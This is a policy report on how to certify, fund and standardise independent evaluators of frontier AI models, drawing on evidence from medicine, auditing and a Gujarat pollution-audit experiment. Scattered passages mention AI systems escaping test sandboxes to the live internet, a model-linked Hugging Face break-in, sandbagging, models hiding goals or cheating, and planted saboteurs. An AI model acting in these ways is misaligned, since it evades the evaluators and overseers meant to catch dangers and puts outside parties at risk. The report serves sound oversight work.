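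Evaluators also read agents' reasoning to investigate why a test went wrong. An exam written today might award marks for checking that reasoning first. If models' reasoning becomes less informative, this approach will work less well each year, and people who passed may keep using it. An anonymous participant in *Going pro?* described the methods for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models, so an evaluator certified on chatbots might have shown little of the skill needed to evaluate agents.

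These changes are a much stronger argument against examining people on particular techniques than against practical tests with planted flaws, where the examiner knows the flaw and can let candidates look for it however they like. The flaws need updating, but nobody has to agree on the best method for finding them.

Interpretation remains the hardest part to test, because competent people disagree. CDT notes little agreement even on which AI risks matter most or how they might arise.

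Certification is also difficult because evaluators need a wide range of skills. Interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study said that technical, legal and risk-management knowledge were all essential, but thought it unlikely that anyone would be deeply expert in all three. A certificate covering all three would therefore either exclude most good specialists or require only superficial knowledge of each subject.

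An examiner could test the team instead. HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, takes this approach in *Expected AI expertise for external assessors*, which requires the team as a whole to have the listed skills. But a list of qualified members doesn't show that they can work together. A lawyer and a statistician may each be excellent and still misunderstand each other's findings, so a team would have to take at least part of the examination together.

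### Do people with credentials do better work?

Nobody appears to have compared certified AI evaluators with uncertified ones on the same models. Other professions provide better evidence, but it is mixed.

The most encouraging study of certification comes from medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed almost 7,000 newly trained American hospital doctors. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were about 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, and about 9% less likely to return to hospital. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors did not predict these outcomes. The study was observational, so high scorers may have differed from low scorers in other ways. Several of the researchers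 worked for the board that sets the examination.

The evidence from medical examinations is a reason not to dismiss written examinations for AI evaluators, but it carries over only partly. Medical examiners can draw on decades of research linking treatments to results, such as which pneumonia treatments have saved patients. Few questions about how to evaluate an AI agent have answers with that kind of support.

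Accreditation of organisations shows smaller effects. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared hospitals accredited by private bodies with hospitals inspected by state agencies. For common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at the others, a difference too small to meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Death rates after surgery were the same. The study suggests that a more prestigious credential may add little to a basic one. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, since both groups had passed some inspection.

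The evidence from teaching is less favourable to credentials. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) used six years of records from New York City schools. It found that a teacher's certification status made at most a small difference to pupils' test scores, while teachers with the same status differed greatly in effectiveness. Results in a teacher's first two years were a better guide to later performance. Like teachers, evaluators learn much of their craft on the job, which favours work samples over certificates for completing a course. But nobody gets feedback on evaluators comparable to the pupils' test scores that schools receive every year.

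A credential can also be a poor signal because of who applies for it. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that "people in the trenches" already have the expertise and don't need another certificate. If newcomers apply and the best evaluators don't, clients could come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience. This seems quite likely for a voluntary certificate in a field where the leading teams have more work than they can do.

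How much a pass means depends mostly on the test. Suppose half of all applicants are competent. If an easy examination passes 95% of the competent applicants and 60% of the others, 61% of certificate holders will be competent. If a practical test passes 99% of the competent applicants and 2% of the others, the figure will be 98%, but both groups could call themselves certified AI evaluators.

### Would a requirement raise the general level?

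A credential could identify good evaluators without creating more of them. To raise the general level of skill, a certification requirement has to keep bad evaluators out or give people a reason to improve, without driving away too many good evaluators.

Licensing midwives in the United States reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%, according to *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020). States and cities began licensing them at different times between 1900 and 1940, which allowed the study to compare places before and after. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) found no such benefit from stricter licensing of dentists. Dental records showed that Air Force recruits from states with tougher rules did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged and earned more.

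The difference probably comes from what the rules added. Many midwives had no formal training, and simple hygiene was known to prevent deadly infections, so a basic requirement could save lives. The dentists were all trained and licensed already, and tougher rules mainly made the profession harder to enter. AI evaluation, like midwifery before the rules, has no minimum standard, and it has a few basic precautions comparable to hand-washing, such as testing whether a sandbox really has no route to the internet. Requiring only these basics could do some good, while a demanding general qualification would be more like the tougher rules for dentists.

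Even a basic requirement has a serious weakness. Certification keeps out the least able evaluators, but the failures of 2026 happened at some of the field's most experienced organisations. The staff of OpenAI, AISI and Irregular would probably have passed any examination that anyone was likely to set. Supporters can reply that an accreditor who watched Irregular at work might have tested the network connection, but that argument supports inspecting organisations' practice much more than certifying individuals.

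Companies may also do only what the rule requires. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of AI hiring tools. The audits use a set measure of bias, and one participant in *Going pro?* complained that they ignore whether the tool is accurate. According to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people".

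Fathom responds that standards should be "floors, not ceilings", stating what an evaluation must achieve and letting the evaluator choose the tests. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that even imperfect standards would create momentum. Others feared that assurance would become a symbolic exercise, and one of them, an auditor, said that a company could meet some criteria in the ISO/IEC 42001 standard with either very little effort or an enormous amount. New York's experience supports this fear. Evaluations will exceed the minimum only if clients have some reason to pay for more, and a developer that wants a certificate mainly to satisfy a regulator has no such reason.

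### The costs of requiring a credential now

Large firms can spread the cost of examinations and paperwork over many clients. A participant in *Going pro?* said the Big Four accountancy firms had won most of the market for audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, because its audit rules are so demanding. Desai also warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

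For a small evaluator, the main burden of certification may be the time it takes. If each of METR's 25 technical staff spent two weeks preparing for an examination, METR would lose 50 weeks of work, about a year of one person's time. A large accountancy firm could put a few specialists through the same examination and lose only a tiny share of its staff's working time.

Requiring certification could raise the average quality of evaluators while reducing the number of good ones. Suppose there are 40 firms, half of them competent, and the requirement removes 18 of the weak firms but also leads five competent ones to leave. The competent share would rise from 50% to 88%, but the number of competent firms would fall from 20 to 15. That loss could outweigh the gain in average quality, because evaluators already get too little time with each model.

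Some of these costs are avoidable. Respondents to a US government consultation suggested a shared board to develop risk-assessment standards, so that organisations would not each pay for the same work. Respondents also suggested that the government or trade associations help with compliance. Both ideas appear in *Required evaluations*, part of a report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency. Singapore already charges applicants no fees. But even with subsidies, a small team would have to spend weeks preparing.

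A credential may also preserve outdated methods, as the UK government feared when it decided against certifying processes. Certifiers take a long time to develop a good examination, and people who have built courses around it have a reason to resist changes. The risk is smaller if the examination rewards finding flaws over following a prescribed procedure.

False reassurance is the drawback of certification that is hardest to measure. A survey cited by Groves and colleagues found that 53% of British respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. Many people would presumably take "tested by certified evaluators" to mean that a model is safe, though AISI says evaluations can't establish this. ForHumanity, a non-profit that trains and certifies AI auditors, has proposed making certified auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance", according to NTIA's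 *Ecosystem requirements*. Liability would make auditors more careful about their claims, but it might also deter small evaluators, who could not afford to lose a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the Illinois audits will begin whether or not anyone has found a way to check auditors' skill. Groves and colleagues argue that the lack of definitive evidence about which assurance methods work should not delay efforts to use them. This is a good argument for developing and trying out credentials now, but it does not show that governments should make a credential compulsory before anyone knows whether it identifies skill.

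### Narrow and expiring credentials

A narrow credential would certify one skill, such as measuring how well an agent can break into a network or finding hidden goals in a model. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* observes that "third-party risk assessment" can describe many different activities. A client would therefore learn very little from a certificate covering all of them. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, for instance in technical testing, risk management and law, and one participant suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced staff.

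Narrow credentials fit the evidence better than a general one. Examiners could start with the skills they can already test and add others as methods improve. A virologist could qualify in biological risk without learning to secure a sandbox. However, clients would have to check what each credential covers. A hurried official may see "certified" and miss that the certificate covers only hacking tests, and a developer could hire evaluators with easy credentials in subjects that hardly matter.

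Putting expiry dates on certificates addresses the problem of outdated knowledge. Toxicologists on the British register renew every five years, which *Going pro?* offers as a model, but five years is far too long for AI. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about sixfold in one year, 200-fold in three and 7,000-fold in five. An evaluator's knowledge would go out of date more slowly, since statistics and careful record-keeping change slowly. Still, someone who last took a test three years ago would have qualified on much weaker models, and current models can easily do almost everything those models could.

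Evidence from medicine suggests that renewing certification has modest benefits. American internists certified before 1990 never had to renew, while later ones did. *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared doctors certified just before and just after the change. The renewal requirement made no difference to avoidable hospital admissions, though patients' costs grew about 2.5% less. Renewal should matter more for AI evaluators because their subject changes faster, but it could easily become a routine of study and written examination, as it mostly was for doctors.

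A yearly practical test would be more useful but much more expensive, because examiners would need a new set of flawed models every year for each ability they certify. They could save money by testing some abilities less often, such as statistics every five years, while still testing agent evaluation every year.

On balance, governments have good reason to pay for a few narrow, practical credentials that expire quickly, but little reason yet to require a general one. If the first versions were voluntary, certifiers could also check that the tests work by asking evaluators with strong records to take them alongside newcomers. If METR's staff did no better than people who had just finished a short course, the certifiers would know to fix the test before a regulator relied on it.

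## Independence from the developer, as distinct from competence

A certificate can show that an evaluator is able to find a danger, but not that the evaluator will report it plainly to a client who would rather not hear about it.

A hypothetical firm tests models for hacking ability and earns half its income from one developer. Its staff find that the developer's new model can take over a company's network in about one in three attempts. The firm puts this figure in an appendix and writes in the summary that the model "shows some ability under favourable conditions". Nothing in the report is false, and an examiner grading the tests would give them full marks. The developer's executives read the summary and release the model without further safeguards.

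A university group that has never had money from a developer and wants none could still test a model carelessly, mistake its refusals for inability, and tell the public in good faith that it can't hack. Real evaluators have also made mistakes when they had no client to please. For example, the team that did badly in the sandbagging game had nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

Suppose a skilled evaluator examines 100 dangerous models and detects the danger in 90, but clearly reports only two thirds of those findings. Readers learn of 60 dangerous models. A weaker evaluator that detects 70 and reports them all is more useful to readers. If the first evaluator were trained to detect all 100 but still reported only two thirds, readers would learn of about seven more, whereas they would learn of 30 more if it clearly reported all 90 of its original findings.

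A credential for skill therefore doesn't solve the first firm's problem, because candidates take the examination when no contract is at stake. It could even make the problem slightly worse, since a favourable report is worth more to a developer when it comes from a certified firm.

Pressure can distort the results even if every evaluator is honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the credit rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake. If five honest evaluators each had an independent 20% chance of missing a certain danger, a developer that could see all five results and choose which to publish would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one clean report.

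### How evaluators are paid

Evaluators get their money from fees, donations, governments or a mix of these. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how independent their outside testers were. OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It did not list Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio under either category, but it said that none of the six evaluators had governance ties to it.

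Google DeepMind said that it checks testers' independence before hiring them and pays them for their time, whatever they conclude. This is sensible, but it covers only the current job. An evaluator who expects to bid for the next model's tests still has a reason to please the developer.

Refusing all fees is difficult for an organisation without generous donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and older industries. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some work, accepts no payment for the rest, and discloses which work is paid.

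METR has gone furthest in avoiding developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It can afford to do so because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). But donors can have preferences too, and someone who gives because they fear AI might prefer an alarming report to an unremarkable one.

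METR uses large amounts of free computing credits from AI companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it doesn't consider such credits a financial incentive, because assessors use them mainly for the evaluations. METR, however, wrote in a disclosure quoted by NPR that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

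Consultancies have a more familiar conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic and given access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business arrangement, and NPR found that neither firm mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

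Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the best-known precedent, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Faculty has done the same. But its parent company profits when businesses adopt Anthropic's products, so a harsh report would cost the parent money even if Faculty's own fee were safe.

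Koivula and Tlaie also point to evaluators who hold shares in an AI company, often because they used to work there and can't yet sell, and to those who later take jobs at a company they assessed. Banning all such ties would remove many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. In a field of a few dozen organisations, it is hard to find staff who are both independent and competent, and the practical choice is often between an expert who discloses a bias and an unbiased novice.

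### Access and the right to publish

Rif Saurous, a member of METR's technical staff, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Other evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state Assembly, that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in.

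The testimony is significant because METR takes no fees from developers. The soft pressure on METR must therefore come mostly from its need for access, since an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill can no longer study that developer's unreleased models.

Developers also control how much time and access outside evaluators get. Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they capped outside testers' usage, though at higher limits than those for ordinary customers.

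Independence also depends on whether the developer keeps a record of the evaluator's test questions, because it could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Google DeepMind said that it does not log outside testers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers not to retain them if the tester asks, where this is technically feasible. SecureBio takes its own precautions, including keeping a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checking whether models do suspiciously worse on those.

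What evaluators may publish depends on when and how they tested. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on a released model. Results from before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them, a requirement OpenAI says is meant to protect confidential information. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, but it shows evaluators any summary of their work so they can correct factual errors. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model documents, which include high-level summaries of outside findings. Anthropic reported that evaluators may publish independently after a company review, with possible redactions.

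A developer's control over the final text of its system card does little harm if evaluators can publish a separate report, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5. This control matters much more when the company's summary is the only account outsiders will see.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a rival.

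Both companies dispute parts of this. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship.

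Anthropic's distinction makes sense for security, but it puts the tightest control on the evaluators least able to resist it. A new firm badly needs a second contract and has no reputation to lose by being lenient. One measure under discussion would also stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but leave the embedded staff with a single client, a form of dependence Koivula and Tlaie warn about.

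The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how skilled investigators can come under pressure even when the developer does not pay them. METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

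The researchers stand by their findings and say that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. But they also acknowledge that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. No outsider can tell how much. Readers' best protection is that the researchers disclosed this, which many evaluators would not have done.

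Barnes, METR's founder, has said that confidentiality agreements and AI companies' informal power do the most to discourage safety-related criticism of those companies. People inside the companies may feel similar pressure. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

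### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants there had to submit regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the readings.

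The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly selected about half of them for a different system with three main changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the plant had no say in it.
- An independent technical team revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are called back-checks.

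In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulate matter (fine particles in the smoke), they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

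Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This reduction was modest compared with the differences between plants, but it came entirely from changing how the auditors worked, without changing the pollution limits.

The old readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect from auditors who knew what answer the client needed. Poor skill can't explain this pattern, because unskilled auditors would have erred in both directions and reported some clean plants as dirty. The new system gave auditors different incentives but no new expertise, and their reports improved.

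The experiment doesn't show which change had the most effect, because the plants in the new system got all of them together. Back-checks might have been enough without random assignment, or random assignment might have achieved little without them. This is a serious gap for anyone designing an AI scheme, because most current proposals would adopt only one or two of the changes.

### What an AI scheme could copy

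Random assignment and a fixed fee from a central pool would carry over fairly easily, because neither requires anyone to know the right answer about a model. But they require enough evaluators to choose from. If only two organisations can run a proper biology assessment and both want to keep a developer's goodwill, choosing between them at random does little to make the assessment independent.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can hold a probe in the same chimney, get nearly the same number, and compare it with the legal limit. In AI, a second team could repeat a fixed set of hacking tasks on the same version of a model and compare success rates. It could also check that the first team made as many attempts as it claimed, or that the summary matched the transcripts. These checks would be worth doing, and they would have caught the hypothetical firm that hid its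 main finding in an appendix.

The analogy fails for the conclusions that matter most, such as whether a model would help a terrorist or is hiding its goals, because nobody can measure these directly. Even when an ability can be measured, a higher score from a second team doesn't show whether the first team was dishonest or just less skilled at elicitation. Paying evaluators extra for agreeing with the back-check would then be a bad idea, because it would teach them to predict the checker's opinion instead of reporting their own.

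The small number of evaluations also weakens random checks. If officials re-examine one report in five, an auditor who falsifies readings in ten pollution reports has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check, while an AI evaluator who softens one report a year has an 80% chance of escaping that year. Officials would need to check most AI reports to deter this, which may be feasible because there are so few.

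A factory auditor also needs much less from the client than an AI evaluator does. Once on site, the auditor can measure the factory's emissions. An AI evaluator needs the developer to provide the right version of the model, remove safeguards, share internal records and answer questions. If the state assigned the evaluator, a resentful developer could meet the formal requirements and still make good work impossible.

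### Changing who chooses and who pays

The experts who advised Governor Newsom suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations. Combined with their proposal for compulsory testing, this would address the soft pressure that Saurous described, because a developer could neither pick a friendlier evaluator nor shut out a strict one. But the state would then have to judge evaluators' competence. An official who cannot tell which of two evaluators is more competent might assign a difficult model to the weaker one, a mistake that a well-meaning developer would have avoided. A sensible version would have the state first establish who is competent in each kind of test, then choose among them by lot.

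Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed this for the long term, writing that funding should come from "pooled or government sources". For now it is paying Accenture itself because it considers the work urgent. Pooled funding has an old precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which include TÜV SÜD.

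With a pool, developers no longer pay directly for reports on their own systems, but its effect depends on who runs it. If the six companies that signed the White House pledge each paid an equal share, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a sixth of the money. A compulsory levy would prevent that, provided the companies didn't also sit on the committee that assigns the work. The California experts proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the proceeds would go to a public computing project, so it would not make auditors more independent.

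Pooled funding also leaves the developer in control of access, and METR's experience suggests that access puts at least as much pressure on evaluators as payment does. If a government could adopt only one of these reforms, it would probably do more good by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer than by changing who pays.

Using several evaluators for each model helps in a different way. Three evaluators who each miss a danger 30% of the time, independently of one another, would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. An evaluator is also less likely to soften a finding if two others may publish it. But these benefits depend on all three being free to publish and not sharing tools or blind spots. False alarms would also increase. If each evaluator independently flags 10% of safe models as dangerous, 27% of safe models will be flagged by at least one of them. The extra work would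 also fall on organisations that are already short of staff and time.

### The open letter and the AI Evaluator Forum

In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter urging the leading companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff, and to protect evaluators from retaliation.

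Editorial control for evaluators is the easiest of these demands for developers to grant and for outsiders to check, because an evaluator can state in its report whether the developer approved the text. It prevents developers from deleting findings but can't prevent evaluators from censoring themselves, so protection from retaliation is just as important. The letter's signatories can't enforce that protection, and a company could punish a critic by no longer inviting them.

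The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce, has turned some of these principles into its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it applies AEF-1. It never accepts funding that depends on its results and lets no developer control its research. It chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and says when it thinks its access was insufficient.

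SecureBio's rule on redactions is the most useful part. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm. For any redaction, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

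A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that trade secrets and reasons for concern can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. Details of how a company trained a model, for example, might be commercially valuable and also explain why the model cheats. Under a voluntary standard, no outsider settles such a dispute, and an evaluator that insists on publishing may risk its access to the next model. A regulator entitled to read the unredacted report, as Illinois officials will be for compliance audits, could at least judge whether the redaction was justified.

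## Ways to bring evaluators to a common level

Readers gain little from evaluators' freedom to publish if they can't compare the results. Suppose one team reports that a model broke into 20% of its test networks, and another reports 45% for the same model. The second team may have made more attempts, had a version of the model that never refused, or been more skilled at evaluation. Proposals to remove such differences aim for uniform methods, comparable results or equally competent evaluators, though people often treat these as one goal.

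Methods are uniform if every team follows the same procedure. Results are comparable if a reader can tell whether a difference between two scores comes from the models or from the testing. Evaluators are equally competent if they would do similarly good work on a problem that no procedure covers.

Consistent scores, skilled evaluators and clear reporting are each possible without the others. Two novices who run the same script will get about the same score, and neither may notice that the grader rejects correct answers. Two experts who choose different prompts may get different scores, but readers can understand the difference if both describe their methods. For example, the American and British institutes scored the same model nine points apart on a reading test and traced the gap to their prompts.

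### Common methods and reporting

The easiest way to reduce the differences between evaluators is to agree on what they should do and record. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, outsiders check whether the developer's own evaluations support its conclusions. In robustness assessments, they test the developer's safety claims with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise or extra staff. These categories don't improve anyone's testing skill, but they are useful because a developer that brings in extra staff and one that opens its reasoning to criticism can both announce a third-party assessment.

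Confirmation can mean repeating a test or reviewing its design. OpenAI's protein test for GPT-5.5 shows why a developer may need both. A second team that repeated the test would probably have got a score near zero again. Only a review of the design would have revealed that the threshold for concern was lower than the score expected from guessing. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a design review cannot catch errors that emerge only when the test runs.

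The forum describes what its members do or are considering, but does not set a standard. It says the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

In 2025, the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed that evaluators should state their aim before they start, describe each evaluation separately, estimate uncertainty, and report enough for others to repeat the work. The network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also records that members favour report templates but could not agree on how flexible these should be.

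A rigid template would suit hacking tests, because nearly every reader needs to know the number of attempts, the tools, the safeguards and the time spent. It would work much less well for an open-ended search for hidden goals. A few required items followed by free text would probably provide most of the benefit. If xAI had reported how many attempts Grok 4.1 had at each Cybench challenge, which would have taken one extra line, readers could have judged its 39% result much better.

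The main documents on methods are the draft that NIST issued in January 2026 and the network's guide from July. Both address the gap between newcomers and experienced teams. NIST wrote its draft for technical staff and thinks automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

With the network's guide, newcomers can follow good practice without first learning it from a failure. For example, NAAIMES calls tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends that evaluators look closely at two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70% to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the end.

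The newcomer can also follow the guide, avoid the original mistake and still get a nearly useless result. In a set of 40 hacking tasks, a quarter is 10 tasks, and a score of 50% on 10 tasks has a margin of error of about 31 points. NAAIMES warns in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. An experienced evaluator would find more tasks or tune on fewer of them, but a checklist can't easily supply that judgement. The guide also doesn't rank the steps for a team that can't do them all, which is what a small team most needs to know.

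The best evidence for common methods comes from the institutes' first joint exercise. Singapore's score on school maths problems was low at first, but moved close to the others once the institutes had found the differences in their set-ups. Uniform methods can make results comparable, at least on questions with clear answers. The exercise didn't test whether uniform methods also make evaluators more competent.

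### Common conditions of access

Two equally good teams will still reach different conclusions if one can only ask the model questions and the other can look inside it. The EU code of practice promises external evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

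- **AL1:** evaluators can query the model and read its answers, and get minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2:** evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information. This might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- **AL3:** evaluators have full access to the model's internals, can train it further, and get comprehensive information. This might suit a step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation.

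Charnock and colleagues believe their levels correspond to the code's references to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but the European Commission could settle on a different interpretation.

Deeper access to a model can make the same test more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to ask many times to estimate that rate, while one who sees the probabilities behind the answers can read it off. Sharing these probabilities carries some risk for the developer, because researchers have shown that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

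The levels also treat time separately from the other conditions. Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days before release. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every report stated the level and how long the evaluators had, readers would be less likely to mistake a lack of access for a lack of skill.

Choosing the access level by how much the model has improved is circular, because evaluators are there partly to find that out. A developer that sincerely believes an update is minor would offer AL1, and evaluators with AL1 might then miss the ability that would have justified AL3. An outside body could reduce this problem by choosing the level itself, or by randomly selecting some supposedly minor updates for deeper access.

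Equal access makes comparisons of skill fairer, but it doesn't make skill more equal and may widen the gap between strong and weak teams. AL3 greatly helps a team that knows how to interpret a model's internal workings, but it adds almost nothing for one that runs public benchmarks with default prompts.

Developers often restrict access because they fear theft or leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that persists when it shouldn't. It rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from simple queries to direct use of the computers the model runs on, and says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each safeguard.

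Assigning responsibility is the most useful part of the RUSI framework, since the faulty tests at Irregular came from a misunderstanding between two organisations. But the framework mainly protects the developer's model from people, so it doesn't fully address incidents like those of 2026, in which the model put outsiders at risk. In October, US agencies issued voluntary practices for that problem, covering incidents during training and evaluation, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

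The RUSI ratings come from three workshops and consultations, with 39 experts in total. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. If developers made the safeguards entry requirements, small evaluators might struggle to afford them. Common security rules could therefore reduce the number of evaluators while raising the standard of those who remain.

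The basic terms for access aren't settled. Both groups call simple querying "black-box" access and partial access to internals "grey-box" access, and they class the probabilities behind a model's answers as grey-box. The auditing proposal discussed below, published in the same month as the work by Charnock and colleagues, classes much the same information as black-box access, its lowest level. An evaluator and a developer could therefore sign a contract for "black-box access" and expect different things.

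### Shared tools and AI agents

Software like the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending questions to the model, dealing with errors and recording what happened. NAAIMES recommends such software because teams make fewer mistakes than when they write their own, and others can repeat their results more easily. The joint maths exercise supports this, since part of the trouble came from the institutes using different software to extract the model's final answer.

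Shared software therefore narrows the gap in execution. It may not narrow the gap in skill, and the closest evidence suggests it could widen it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, an AI assistant more than tripled the auditors' average success rate, but about half of them never succeeded, with or without it. If all the auditors made similar numbers of attempts, the other half's success rate must have risen from about 8% to about 28%, leaving the weakest half further behind.

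That study covered only one task and one assistant, and more practice or a better assistant might have helped the weakest auditors catch up. Still, the pattern is plausible, because people need some skill to tell which of a tool's suggestions are worth following.

AI agents that carry out a whole evaluation might avoid this problem, since a novice could start one as easily as an expert could. But the user's skill still matters. In Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, it took an experienced researcher to find the two that the agent's report had not exposed. A novice using the same agent might have relied on the report and missed them.

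A fault in a shared tool also affects every developer that uses it. Irregular supplied test environments to four developers, and models at all four reached the live internet because of what the firm later called one issue. If each developer had used a different supplier, there might have been more mistakes in total, but the same mistake would have been unlikely to affect all four.

AI graders carry a similar risk. In the institutes' third joint exercise, they tended to be more lenient than human graders. If every evaluator used the same AI grader, their results would agree closely but all err in the same direction, and readers would tend to take the agreement as confirmation that the results were correct.

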